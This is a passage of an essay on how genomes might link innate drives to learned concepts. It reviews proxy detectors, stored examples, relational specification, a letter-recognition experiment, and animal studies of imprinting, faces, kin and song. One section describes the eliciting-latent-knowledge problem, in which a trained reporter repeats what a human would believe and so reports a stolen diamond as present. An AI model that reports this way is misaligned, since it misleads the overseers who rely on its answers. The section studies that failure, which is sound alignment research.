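Turner didn't think that imprinting counts against his argument. He said that all the examples involve things the senses detect directly, and he had accepted from the start that the genome can access those. Byrnes's sketch of the gosling gives him some support, since its readout takes mainly visual input and learns what the mother looks like. One commenter proposed a similar mechanism for families, with an innate face detector and a store for the face seen most often in early childhood. Turner agreed that the genome could build this mechanism, but doubted that the mechanism would locate the concept of "family" in the child's world model.

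The commenter who distinguished the two roles had guessed that the genome reaches about half the items on Turner's list, including power, family, status and getting scammed, through rough proxies. Turner asked what the proxy could be for something less visible, such as "someone is cheating me". It would have to match that concept reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. He had considered signs of anger in the body or some scan of the brain, and found both implausible. The commenter had pointed out that people have specific bodily reactions to some items on the list. Turner saw no reason to think such reactions were more likely if the genome had access to the concepts than if it didn't.

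In a comment on the essay, Cannell suggests candidate proxies for several emotions, but he doesn't think that everything requires a proxy. For example, he explains the fear of death by a general drive to keep one's ability to act, which death ends.

His account of empathy is the most convincing. People display their emotions in facial expressions, tone of voice, blinking and pupil size, and Cannell thinks we have innate detectors for these signs. The detectors would provide labels for learned concepts such as "she is sad", which the brain could use when it imagines how someone will feel. These displays may have evolved partly because it is useful for others to read them, so a simple detector would have many signs to use. The condition from the example still applies. "Her face looks sad" will agree with the detector more often than "she is sad", since actors cry on stage and some people grieve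 with a straight face. Cannell also proposes a second source of labels, which is the response of a person's own emotional circuits when she simulates someone else's experience. That could connect the concept to feelings that don't show, but only if the simulation is roughly right.

Connecting the learned concept "she is sad" to an innate signal isn't enough to make anyone kind, because the same signal could lead to pity or gloating. A comment under *Neuroscience of human social instincts* notes that even if another person's pain hurts us, the brain could stop the hurt by cutting the link between their pain and ours or by avoiding the thoughts that lead to it. Cannell suggests that sympathy depends on kinship, and that the brain estimates kinship by how much of the cortex it devotes to modelling a person. But to measure how much cortex represents a particular cousin, an innate circuit would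 first have to identify the cells that represent him, which is the original information inaccessibility problem.

Cannell proposes two steps for jealousy. First, innate detectors for attractive features ground attraction to a particular person. Then other detectors respond to signs of interest, such as gaze, smiles, laughter and touch, and together with the first signal they select the concept "the person I desire is attracted to someone else". Proxies could select concepts that the senses don't detect directly in this way. Once a readout has grounded one concept, its output is in a known location, so an innate circuit can combine it with new detectors into a more specific proxy. Asterisk mentions a computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that builds concepts in a similar order. It learns to recognise hands from simple cues about what sets other things in motion, then uses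 hands to learn where people are looking.

However, each step adds errors. If each of three steps found the right concept 90% of the time, all three would succeed only about 73% of the time. The cues for jealousy also fit several concepts, since people smile at, laugh with and touch their friends and siblings. The brain would need enough examples of how rivals differ from friends to tell them apart, but many people feel jealous before they have ever watched a partner flirt. Cannell notes that people get angry at objects but rarely jealous of them. This is consistent with his account, but also with others, because a rival has to be someone the partner could desire.

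Cannell groups anger with vengeance and the sense of justice, as forms of a drive to punish wrongdoers even when doing so hurts the punisher. This is closest to Turner's example, but Cannell doesn't name a detector for it. He points out that people get angry at inanimate objects, a mistake which suggests that a crude proxy triggers anger. The trigger might be the sudden loss of an expected reward, which the brain can register without any concept of cheating. But a hailstorm that ruins a harvest produces the same loss, so "disappointment" would match this signal better than "someone is cheating me".

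A chain of proxies could narrow the signal, for example by requiring that another person was present when the loss occurred, but it still wouldn't identify a cheat. Unlike someone who shows her grief, a swindler tries to look like an honest trader, and his victim may discover the loss weeks later from a bank statement. The signal would also fire immediately when a competitor wins a fair race.

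## Specifying a concept by examples or by its relations to other concepts

A single detector is unlikely to pick out a concept like being cheated. A designer could instead collect a few cases that the concept must cover, or describe how it relates to other concepts, and then look for whatever in the network fits. She wouldn't have to know beforehand where the network will store the concept.

### Searching with stored examples

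One commenter on Turner's essay imagined a genome that contains a handful of pictures of trees. Once the brain has developed, some process runs through the pictures and looks for the neuron that responds to them most strongly. The commenter didn't believe that genomes contain pictures, but thought evolution could compress the same information into a small space. The stored items constrain the concept, and other constraints are possible. For instance, trees stay in place, so activity that flickers on and off while the scene stays the same probably doesn't represent "tree".

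In principle, a short list of examples could be enough. Suppose a brain has 10¹¹ neurons, one of which stands for trees, and each stored example rules out half of the remaining candidates. After 37 examples, only about one neuron is left, because 2³⁷ is roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹. Specifying the neuron's address would also take 37 bits, but the examples would work wherever learning had put the neuron. Real examples would narrow the search more slowly. A neuron that responds to leaves would also respond to almost every picture of a tree, so the list would also need things like hedges and telegraph poles, to which the right neuron should not respond. And if the brain spreads "tree" over many neurons, the search has to consider combinations of them.

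A programmer can easily specify a concept by examples, since this amounts to fitting a probe with very few labels. She can keep ten photographs on a disk and show them to the network whenever she likes. A genome has no obvious way to show examples to a brain. It could encode a circuit that recognises suitable scenes when they occur, but that circuit would be an innate detector, and the method would become proxy matching.

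### Eliciting latent knowledge

The commenter pointed out that this is the simplest approach to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, set out the problem in 2021. The main example is an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show, and to do this well it has to represent what is happening in the room. Its designers want to ask it whether the diamond is still there, so they train a reporter, a readout that turns the AI's internal activity into answers, on cases where they know the right answer.

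The questions are deliberately about facts. If the AI answers them truthfully, people can judge its plans by their own values, and nobody has to write those values down.

Unfortunately, the training cases fit two different reporters. The first translates what the AI has worked out about the diamond, and the second works out what a person would believe after watching the camera footage. If the designers have labelled 10,000 cases correctly, both reporters answer all of them correctly. Suppose a thief then steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the AI's world model registers the theft. The first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the second answers that it is still there.

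Another 10,000 cases of the same kind wouldn't separate the two reporters, and mistakes in the labels would make the problem worse. Suppose thieves had fooled the designers in 20 of the cases. The translator's answers would then contradict 20 labels, while the answers of the reporter that imitates people would match them all. Training would favour the wrong reporter, for the same reason that "large moving thing" was favoured over "mother" in the chick's brain.

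The commenter thought the simple approach works in people and probably in many of the networks of 2022, but doubted it would keep working for an AI far more capable than people. On this view, the genome did solve information inaccessibility, but in a way that designers of very advanced AI can't rely on. Turner warned against treating the claim about people as fact, since nobody has observed a brain locating a concept by stored examples. He compared such schemes to AI safety proposals that nobody can refute on the spot but that fail when tried.

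### Whether people's concepts are similar enough

The commenter thought a genome could even pick out death this way. Death follows serious illness and pain, it resembles dreamless sleep, and it happens to other creatures, which then can no longer do anything. Whatever fits all these clues is probably the concept of death or something close to it. Turner replied that many of the clues are inaccessible too. A genome that can't locate "death" may well be unable to locate "serious illness".

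Pope objected that human concepts vary too much for this to work with anything moderately abstract. Cultures have very different ideas of death, and adults often have to explain to children that a dead person isn't asleep or far away. If the aversion to death were innate, he would expect children to acquire it as soon as they understood what death is. He thinks the fear follows from people's other values, just as he would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal even though evolution can't have given him a specific aversion to that.

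According to the commenter, only the essential properties have to match. People who believe in ghosts still know that a dead lion can't kill them, and would presumably admit that a ghost can't do everything a living person can. The concept that best fits the clues includes ghosts in some brains and not in others, but the search succeeds either way.

This is a good answer to the point about cultures, because a search for the best fit ignores differences that the clues don't cover. It doesn't answer the point about children. The commenter conceded that the fear of death might derive from other fears, such as the fear of losing all influence over events. But those fears seemed just as abstract to the commenter, who thought there was a good chance that the genome anchors some of them by examples.

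A few examples also leave borderline cases of a concept undecided. Ten clear cases of death don't determine whether someone in a permanent coma is dead. The commenter counted this in favour of the theory, because people do disagree about such cases, as one would expect if evolution had specified only the cases that mattered to our ancestors.

Another advantage of stored examples is that they refer to things in the world rather than to an internal code, so after an ontology shift the agent can go back to them and look for a new concept that covers them. Pope had pointed out that people don't lose their morality when they learn quantum physics. The commenter replied that his own theory predicts this, and also predicts occasional trouble, as when someone decides that physics leaves no room for free will and has to rethink what blame means.

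### Relative position and people born blind

Describing death as what follows serious illness defines one concept by its relation to another. Another commenter suggested that the genome might encode how far apart concepts lie, and where a few simple ones will form, such as "something hot is touching my elbow". The locations of the other concepts would then follow geometrically from those distances and known locations.

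The idea resembles drawing a map from a table of distances. The distances between twenty towns are enough to draw a map of them, but not to determine which way to turn it or whether it is a mirror image. Adding the true positions of three towns that don't lie on one line leaves only one possible map. Concepts in a neural network lie in a space with far more dimensions, and a space of 100 dimensions would require 101 known points.

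Turner had considered a version of this idea in his essay and rejected it because of people born blind. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so he infers that their concept of "person" lies in a very different position relative to their other concepts. An innate circuit that checked the position usual in sighted people would miss it. Since blind people care about others too, Turner argues that the circuit either isn't an important cause of caring about people or doesn't exist, and he thinks it doesn't exist.

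The commenter replied that this evidence concerns the brain's physical layout, and that nobody knows how that layout corresponds to the algorithm the brain runs. The concept of "person" might have the same place in the algorithm even if its physical location in the brain has changed.

Turner's argument works well against a circuit that measures position in millimetres. It is weaker against other kinds of relations, such as which concepts tend to be active together. "Person" and "voice" go together for blind and sighted people alike, wherever their brains store them. Turner also assumes that a blind child has no second innate route to the same concept, such as through voices or touch. However, a circuit needs physical connections, and the commenter didn't explain how a genome could build one that detects relations rather than positions.

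### Recognising letters without labels

Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024), in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, built a small artificial system that does identify a concept by its relations to other concepts. They start from an anecdote about a beaver raised by people from infancy. Nobody had taught it to build dams, but it built one indoors from household items. Its genes can't have contained a description of those items. The researchers ask how a designer could build in a response to an abstract concept, such as "stackable object", without knowing how the learner's senses will represent it. This problem is harder than Turner's version in one respect, because his designer knows where the sensory signals arrive and what they encode.

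They replaced the beaver's world with English text. A network receives a sequence of about two million images, each showing one handwritten letter from Wikipedia text, with spaces and punctuation left out. Any letter may appear as a capital or in lower case. They also scrambled the 784 pixels in the same way for every image, so the network can't rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together. The network has 26 outputs, one for each letter, but it is never told which letter an image shows.

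The network does have an innate table of letter pairs, which the researchers compiled from Wikipedia and never changed during training. The table gives the probability that one letter follows another. After t, for example, the next letter is h about 14% of the time.

Let e(i, x) be the probability that the network assigns to letter x for image i. The table turns this into a prediction for the next image:

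d(i+1, y) = Σₓ Bi(y | x) · e(i, x)

where Bi(y | x) is the table's entry for y after x. If the network is certain that an image shows t, the prediction for h is 0.14. If it is undecided between t and q, the prediction falls to about 0.07, since h almost never follows q. The network also looks at the next image directly, and training pushes the two judgements towards agreement. For a batch of B images, the loss is

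L = −(1/B) · Σᵢ log( Σⱼ d(i, j) · e(i, j) / Σₖ e(k, j) )

One can think of the expression inside the logarithm as a guessing game. The table's prediction for an image supplies a letter, and a player who is told only that letter has to find the image among all those the network labels with it. The loss is low if the player has a good chance of finding it. If the network labeled every image e, the player would have to guess among a million images, so the network can't get a low loss by always giving the same answer.

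The frequencies of single letters wouldn't be enough. In the Wikipedia text, l and h each make up about 3.67% of the letters, so a network that swapped the two would still produce the right frequencies. The pair table would reveal the mistake, because l follows t much less often than h does. Single-letter frequencies also constrain only how many images are classified as h, not which ones. A network could match them by labelling a random 3.67% of the images h, or by ignoring the images and giving every one the letter frequencies as its 26 probabilities.

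The researchers also could not sort the images by appearance first and then work out which letter each group stood for, as in a newspaper cipher. A handwritten "a" often looks more like an "o" than a "z" with a crossbar looks like a "z" without one. When they sorted the images into 26 groups by similarity, even the best possible matching of groups to letters labeled only 29% of the images correctly, compared with 12% for labeling every image "e".

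Most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment of images to letters, so the researchers trained 64 networks from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. They found it unsatisfying that such a simple task took three hours on a graphics processor. A network they trained with labels also reached a very low loss, so the problem was in the search rather than the loss function.

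To test for an innate response, the researchers chose the trigger word "fnord", which characters in the *Illuminatus!* novels innately fear. A fixed detector multiplies the network's probabilities for f, n, o, r and d over five consecutive images and fires if the product exceeds a threshold. The researchers didn't tune the detector with labelled examples, but they did set the threshold based on how often the word would occur in the test.

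They then repeated everything with photographs instead of handwriting. Apples stood for "a", aquarium fish for "b", beds for "f" and buses for "n".

| What guided the training | Handwritten letters | Photographs | "fnord" in handwriting | "fnord" in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-pair table | 82% | 23% | 99.9% | 85% |
| Single-letter frequencies (better of two versions) | 4% | 5% | 69% | 56% |
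| Labels | 82% | 33% | not reported | not reported |
| Chance | 3.8% | 3.8% | 50% | 50% |

On handwriting, the table worked almost as well as labels. The low score on photographs is partly due to the small network, which got only a third of them right even with labels. The word is easier to detect than a letter because five weak pieces of evidence add up.

The method also worked for 2,000 other triggers of two to eleven letters, averaging 99% accuracy in handwriting and 84% in photographs. Half of them were random strings, and some never occurred in the training text. So a designer can build in a response to something the learner has never encountered, as long as the learner does encounter its parts.

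The order in which one network learned the photographs shows the effect of the relations. It recognised e, the most common letter, first, but it recognised h two thousand training steps before o, which is more than twice as common. Pickett and colleagues suspect that the frequent pair "th" helped it learn h.

### What the letter experiment leaves out

The network's 26 outputs exist from the start, the table refers to them by position, and training matches each one to the right images. As in gradient routing, the designer chooses in advance where each concept will be represented, but uses relations instead of labels. The network has no separate world model to search, but for someone who only wants to attach a reward to a concept, this approach may be just as useful. The researchers mention attaching a reward to their detector as a direct extension, though they tested only detection, not actions.

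They also had unusually good information. They knew there were exactly 26 categories and that every image belonged to one of them, and they took the table from the same body of text as the training sequence. They didn't test the table on other kinds of English or other languages. A beaver's genes could only encode statistics from its ancestors' rivers, which may differ from its own.

The table's size is another obstacle. The letter table has 26 × 26 = 676 entries, but a table for 30,000 words would have 900 million. At one byte per entry, it would take up nearly all of the human genome's capacity. Pickett and colleagues suggest that a trained language model might replace the table. That could help an AI designer, but a genome would need a much shorter summary of how concepts are related.

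They hope their result bears on human drives such as the wish for social acceptance. Children might learn this wish because other people's approval tends to come with food, or it might be innate, like imprinting in birds. The experiment shows that an innate response to something abstract is possible without fixed wiring to the senses, but it gives no evidence about which explanation is true of people.

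### Copying relations from one network to another

If different networks arranged their concepts alike, a programmer wouldn't have to write down the relations between concepts by hand. She could find "tree" in one network, record its distances to a thousand other concepts, and then search another network for a concept with the same distances.

Results from translation are somewhat encouraging for specifying concepts by their relations. Language software often represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. Pickett and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Conneau and others that matches the embeddings of two languages, such as English and Chinese, without parallel texts. It looks for a single matrix W that maps one language's embeddings, X, onto the other's, Y, so that WX ≈ Y. This works only to the extent that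 the two sets of embeddings have a similar shape. The method also starts from finished embeddings, whereas the letter network had to form its categories and identify them at the same time.

Some researchers go further and propose that large networks converge on much the same arrangement of concepts even when they learn from different kinds of data, because all the data come from the same world. If this idea, called the Platonic representation hypothesis, is true, relations between concepts would be much easier to copy. But the average match could be excellent even if the concept that matters matched badly. For example, 990 of 1,000 concepts could line up perfectly while "honesty" was among the other ten.

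The method can fail because of symmetry, even when two networks match perfectly. "Left" has almost the same relations to "left hand" and "left turn" as "right" has to "right hand" and "right turn", so swapping all the lefts and rights would hardly change the distances. One labelled example would be enough to tell them apart, so combining relations with a few examples is likely to work better than using either alone.

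### A coarse world model from birth

In Kosoy's proposal, the agent never has to search for the concepts that matter to its reward, because it starts with a rough version of them. This innate knowledge is a coarse model of the world that lists hidden states and gives rules for how the agent's actions change them and what the agent observes in each. Kosoy's mathematics lets these rules leave many details open. The agent fills them in by learning, but considers only models that refine the coarse one.

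Suppose the coarse model has just two states, "alone" and "with someone". A child's learned model might have thousands, including "Grandfather is asleep next door" and "the neighbour is at the gate". Let π be the rule that assigns each detailed state s to a coarse one. The reward is then

R(s) = r(π(s))

If r is 1 for "with someone" and 0 for "alone", the child gets a reward for being with her sleeping grandfather, even though she can't see or hear him. The reward can depend on hidden facts because the coarse model includes them. But it can't be higher for her grandfather than for the neighbour, because only the learned model distinguishes between them.

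The letter network is a small example of this arrangement. Its coarse model consists of 26 hidden states and a table of which states follow which, and the network learns what each state looks like. Kosoy's example of a coarse concept is "other humans", which would require a much richer model. If the genome contains such a model, an innate circuit could respond to thoughts about other people. Turner considered this very unlikely in his essay.

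Her reasons are mathematical rather than drawn from studies of the brain. She wants a simple general theory of agents whose goals concern the world and not just their sense data, and this is the best outline she has found. She leaves open when such an agent can learn reliably, which is hard to determine because some mistakes are irreversible. Another participant in the discussion noted that an organism could learn to behave as the theory describes without that behavior being encoded in its genes. This matters less for a programmer, who can build in the coarse model if they can write it.

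### Minds with unfamiliar concepts

Examples can specify concepts that the agent already has and that people can recognise on sight, such as "tree" or "dead animal". Relations can in principle specify concepts that have no typical appearance, such as being cheated. In a typical case of cheating, one person promises something, another pays for it, and it never arrives, and the first person knew all along that it wouldn't. A designer who could specify "promise" and "pay" might be able to use them to specify "cheat". Pope would probably not be optimistic, since he expects tricks of this kind to work for concepts near the senses and to fail quickly for deeper ones.

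All of this assumes that the agent has roughly the concept the designer is looking for. The commenter who proposed stored examples thinks that a very capable AI might not have it. People treat a coin toss as random because they can't compute the spin of the coin and the movement of the air. A mind that could compute them would have less use for the concept of a fair coin. Other concepts, like those of thermodynamics, are useful only to someone who has discovered them, and an AI might discover many that people lack. The commenter takes seriously the hypothesis that many different minds arrive at the same natural concepts, but doesn't assume it is true.

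A search for the best fit always finds something, even if the AI doesn't have the concept. Suppose an AI predicts people's behaviour from their cells and has no single pattern for "person". A search using ten stored photographs of people would still return a pattern, perhaps one that responds to clothes. A search using relations would have the same problem, because the AI might also lack patterns for "promise" and "friend". The designer could reject poor fits, but that wouldn't rule out the reporter that imitates people in the diamond case, because it fits perfectly.

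## Evidence from animals: imprinting, faces, kin, song and salt

Cannell proposes that an innate signal selects a learned concept because the two usually occur together. If so, an animal raised where the signal accompanies something else should become attached to the wrong thing. Biologists have tested this many times on newly hatched chicks. Comparable experiments on faces, relatives, song and salt are scarcer, and some of their results conflict.

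### Imprinting on a red box

A chick can walk soon after hatching, but it is safest close to its mother. In its first few days it learns what she looks like and follows her, which biologists call filial imprinting. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes experiments that replace the hen with a rotating red box or blue cylinder, lit from inside. Each chick sees only one of these objects during training and later chooses between the two. Its preference score is the percentage of its approach that goes towards the familiar object, so 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approached only that object.

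Fifteen minutes of training can give chicks a preference that lasts at least two days. Chicks that train for an hour score about the same, but their preference holds up better if they see the other object the next day. The critical period is short and depends partly on thyroid hormones, but even extra doses can't extend it beyond about ten days after hatching.

So imprinting goes wrong in the way proxy matching predicts. The innate signal seems to be a response to conspicuous moving things, and it selects the hen only because she is the most conspicuous moving thing near an ordinary nest. But a chick could make this mistake just by storing a picture of whatever it sees most, without any concept of its mother.

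Better evidence for a concept comes from an experiment in which some chicks saw two views of a model hen alternate quickly and others saw them alternate more slowly. The chicks that saw the quicker alternation later took longer to learn that only one view brought gentle warmth when approached, which suggests that they had come to treat the two views as one thing. Chicks can also learn to recognise an individual. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, a wild relative of the farm chicken, they preferred it to another with similar plumage.

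The memory forms in a small part of the chick's forebrain called the IMM. If experimenters remove the IMM before training, the chick doesn't imprint. In one experiment, researchers bypassed the eyes by stimulating the IMM electrically for five hours, either 1.5 or 4.5 times a second. The chicks afterwards approached a light that flashed at the rate they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

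A genome could plausibly connect this region to the circuits for following, but it would have trouble tying those circuits to particular cells, because the cells that respond to the training object change. Their number rises, falls, and rises again to about three times its original level within a day. Sleep also affects the result. Chicks that could rest in the hours after training scored 84.8 on average, while chicks that could rest only later scored 56.2. If the right half of the IMM is intact, a second store takes over during the following day, although nobody knows where in the brain it is. This fits Turner's view that the exact neural address of what an animal learns is unpredictable. The chick still follows the right object, so its innate circuits must have some way of reaching the memory that doesn't depend on a fixed list of cells.

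### What chicks prefer before they imprint

Gabriel Horn and his collaborators found that chicks are drawn to a stuffed jungle fowl even if they have never seen a hen. This preference appears only after some mild disturbance, such as moving the chick from a dark incubator to a running wheel. It isn't very specific, since chicks are also drawn to a stuffed duck and to a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

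A nerve toxin that impairs imprinting leaves this preference intact, so the two must depend on different mechanisms. McCabe describes the resulting two-process theory, in which the innate preference brings the chick close to some suitable animal and imprinting then teaches the chick what that animal looks like. The innate preference plays the role of Cannell's innate proxy, and what the chick learns plays the role of the target concept.

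Horn's group thought that the hen's head and neck attracted the chicks. But *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* points out that this conclusion rested mostly on indirect or negative evidence. For example, the chicks showed no preference between a complete stuffed hen and a hen's head on top of a box. That might mean only the head matters, or that the test couldn't detect a difference.

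Other experiments have found simpler preferences. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, report that newly hatched chicks spontaneously approach red things and large things. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* reports that they are also drawn to face-like patterns, objects that start moving by themselves, and the way animals move, even when it is shown only by a few points of light. According to *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object*, movement and sound attract them most effectively.

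So the proxy may consist of several crude detectors, and a hen would set off more of them than a red box would. This should make mistakes rarer in nature than in the laboratory. It would also explain why chicks form a stronger preference for an object they would have approached anyway, as *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* reports. Mistakes aren't always permanent. Chicks that had imprinted on a box or a cylinder liked it less after living with other chicks.

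### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Babies turn their eyes towards face-like patterns immediately after birth, when much of their cortex is still immature. John Morton and Mark Johnson explained this in 1991 with a two-process theory modelled on the one for chicks. A crude innate mechanism, Conspec, directs the baby's attention to faces, and a second process, Conlern, then learns from them. If they are right, Conspec provides the innate signal, and the learned target is the baby's knowledge of faces, including its mother's.

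Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face, which researchers can't do with human babies. When he then showed them photographs, they preferred both human and monkey faces to other things, and could tell individual faces of both kinds apart. For the next month, each monkey saw faces of only one species. Soon afterwards it could still distinguish those faces, but had marked difficulty with the other species. It seems that the monkeys had a broad innate preference for faces, and that experience then narrowed which faces they could easily tell apart.

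The second experiment had a different result. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three monkeys raised by humans who wore welders' masks. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain, and they had toys, daily play and furry moving dummies for company. The researchers compared their brain scans with those of four normally raised monkeys. Normal monkeys are born without face patches, small areas in the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to objects, but all have them by about 200 days old. The three monkeys raised without seeing faces had weak face patches or none.

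The rest of this part of their brains developed well. Areas for bodies and scenes were in the usual places, and areas for hands were larger than normal, averaging 311 cubic millimetres of responsive tissue compared with 202. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that even after the deprived monkeys were able to see faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys. So the genome evidently doesn't supply a finished face area, and there may be a critical period for learning one.

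Face patches form in much the same places in every normal monkey, and Arcaro and colleagues explain this without an innate plan for faces. A newborn monkey's visual system already has a map of the visual field, in which one strip handles the centre of gaze. Normal monkeys look straight at faces, so faces keep falling on that strip, and cells there learn to respond to them. A learned concept can therefore have a fairly predictable location even though the genome doesn't specify one for it. This resembles the routing of learning that Turner came to consider possible in 2024, except that the animal does the routing by where it looks. But the explanation only predicts a region a few millimetres across, not which cells within it will respond to faces.

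### Do monkeys look at faces by instinct?

Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where the monkeys looked. Normal monkeys preferred faces even before they had face patches, but deprived monkeys did not. The researchers concluded that looking at faces isn't innate, which contradicts Sugita. In a later review, *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network*, Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone (2019) argue that face perception develops by the same rules as the rest of the cortex, with no special programme for faces. *Face processing in animal models* supports Sugita's view and interprets the studies of deprived monkeys as evidence for a coarse hard-wired representation of faces.

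The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a preference for faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* notes that monkeys also tend to fixate on small round parts of objects when a picture contains no face. An animal that innately likes small round shapes would often look at eyes, and whether it seemed to prefer faces would depend on what else the photographs contained. This can't fully explain Sugita's results, because his monkeys also told one face from another. The evidence against an innate preference is also limited, because a preference present at birth might fade in an animal that never sees a face, and three monkeys are a small sample.

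Cannell's proposal is compatible with either explanation of Sugita's results. A liking for round shapes could serve as an innate proxy for faces, because most of the small round things an infant sees up close are probably eyes. But if Arcaro and colleagues are right, the proxy would have to be even less specific, or normal monkeys would have to learn to look at faces because faces come with food and comfort.

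### A face detector in the midbrain

Some recordings support Cannell and Byrnes's suggestion that the superior colliculus contains an innate visual detector. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) recorded from 605 neurons there, of which 216 responded to pictures. These neurons responded fastest to a crude face made of three dark blobs on a bright oval. The researchers took the colliculus to be a pathway that bypasses the primary visual cortex. In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, Le, Le and colleagues (2020) later argued that the colliculus contains an innate template for faces.

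The timing of a response doesn't show which route the signal took, though. The colliculus gets some signals straight from the eye and others that have first gone through a relay station to the visual cortex. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2024), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*, put the direct fibres at only about 10% of those leaving the retina.

Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) separated the two routes in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*. They showed two adult macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and man-made objects. The five groups were alike in contrast, size and fineness of detail, so those features couldn't explain a preference for faces. About half of the 222 neurons responded differently to the groups by 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and nearly all of those preferred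 faces. At that point, a classifier could use the neurons' activity to distinguish faces from the other pictures with 80% accuracy. Neurons in the temporal cortex typically take 80 to 100 milliseconds to distinguish objects.

The researchers then injected a drug that temporarily silenced the relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. The monkeys failed to move their eyes to a target in the affected part of the visual field 13% of the time before the injection and 90% of the time during the silencing. The 114 neurons recorded throughout almost stopped responding to pictures, whatever the pictures showed. The direct fibres from the eye still worked but weren't enough to produce a response.

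This is a problem for the idea that the Steering Subsystem senses the world independently of the cortex. At least in adult monkeys, its face detector needs the cortex, which belongs to the Learning Subsystem. But the detector may still be innate. The early visual cortex has an orderly map from birth, so the genome could in principle connect a fixed detector to it, much as it could to the eye.

Yu and colleagues built a simple model of the early visual cortex, with filters that respond to edges and a readout that adds up their outputs. It recognised faces about 80% of the time, like the neurons. However, they had fitted the readout to labelled pictures, so the model shows that the early visual cortex carries enough information for a crude face detector, but not that the genome could set the readout's weights. The monkeys were also adults, so they may have learned the preference. Recordings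 from newborn or face-deprived monkeys would be much more informative.

Whether the detector teaches the cortex anything is also uncertain. Richard Krauzlis, who led the study, says in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover a new face-detecting brain circuit* (2024) that he believes the detector may drive the development of more advanced face recognition. The closest evidence comes from *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2025). Silencing the colliculus made neurons in one face patch less selective for faces, mainly in the first moments of their response. So the midbrain influences the area where knowledge of faces is stored, as a teaching signal would have to. But this effect was immediate, and the researchers didn't test whether silencing the colliculus changed what the neurons later learned.

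Cannell's account of empathy relies on innate detectors for the signs of emotion. In a September 2026 preprint, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis found that one group of neurons quickly responds more strongly to threatening faces, while another responds more strongly to fearful faces after a delay. If these responses turn out to be innate, the neurons could supply the labels that Cannell's account needs.

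### Kin and mates

Animals can't perceive genetic relatedness directly, so they have to rely on cues. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides proposed in 2007 that people use two cues to recognise a sibling. The first is seeing their own mother care for the other child as a newborn, and the second is living with that child for years while growing up. Only an older sibling can use the first cue, so a younger one has to rely on the second. In questionnaires, people with stronger cues reported doing more for their siblings and feeling more disgust at the thought of sex with them.

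The learned target here is the concept of a particular person, and the cues determine how one feels about that person. The first cue would already require a learned concept, since a child has to recognise its mother before it can notice whom she is feeding. The mechanism would then be a chain of proxies like the one Cannell proposes for jealousy.

But questionnaires can't show that either cue is innate. Children who share a home for years have ordinary reasons to become fond of each other, and they also learn what their families think of incest. If the theory is right, unrelated children who grow up together should feel much as siblings do toward each other, and siblings who first meet as adults should not, but learning from experience alone could also produce this pattern.

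Researchers can decide which animals grow up together. McCabe describes experiments in which young male Japanese quail preferred females that looked slightly different from their nestmates. Quail of both sexes preferred their first cousins to the birds they had grown up with. Chickens have a similar preference for slightly unfamiliar birds, but it doesn't appear if experimenters damage the IMM shortly after the chick hatches.

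Birds seem to use the same kind of memory for two opposite purposes. Chicks stay close to what is familiar, and adults look for a mate that differs from it slightly. This would be hard to explain if early experience only attached a fixed reward to the familiar appearance. It makes more sense if the brain produces a signal of how familiar another bird looks, and several innate circuits use that signal in different ways. None of these circuits requires a concept of kinship, so a quail raised with unrelated birds should treat them as relatives.

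Sheep and goats make a similar mistake. Keith Kendrick and colleagues reported in 1998 that newborn males swapped between the two species grew up to prefer mates of their foster mother's species. Any innate signals that direct sexual interest didn't outweigh what the males had learned from their foster mothers.

### A song to copy

A young songbird memorises the song of an older bird, its tutor, then practises thousands of times until its own song matches. According to Asterisk, certain dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. This feedback is sharp while the bird practises alone. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so the bird performs the song without revising it.

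Songbirds have an innate urge to copy a song, but they learn the melody from a tutor. The reward for copying therefore depends on a learned memory, whereas the reward for sugar needs only a taste. The copying reward can't correct a bad choice of tutor, because a bird that had memorised the wrong song would presumably get the same reward for copying it faithfully.

Asterisk suggests that the bird first develops something like a Thought Assessor for how well its song matches the tutor's. More simply, the genome could set aside a fixed place for storing the tutor's song. The brain could then compare the bird's own song with the stored one without having to find a concept in its world model. The dopamine signals fit both explanations, so birdsong is good evidence that an innate circuit can use a learned standard, but not that it can locate an abstract concept.

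### A lever that predicts salt

Very salty water disgusts rats unless they are short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, used this to test whether a new bodily need can change how an animal responds to something it has learned to avoid.

The experiment used twelve rats, each with an implanted tube leading into its mouth. Whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall, a solution about three times as salty as seawater ran through the tube. A second lever came with sugar water and a third with nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of them. They soon turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

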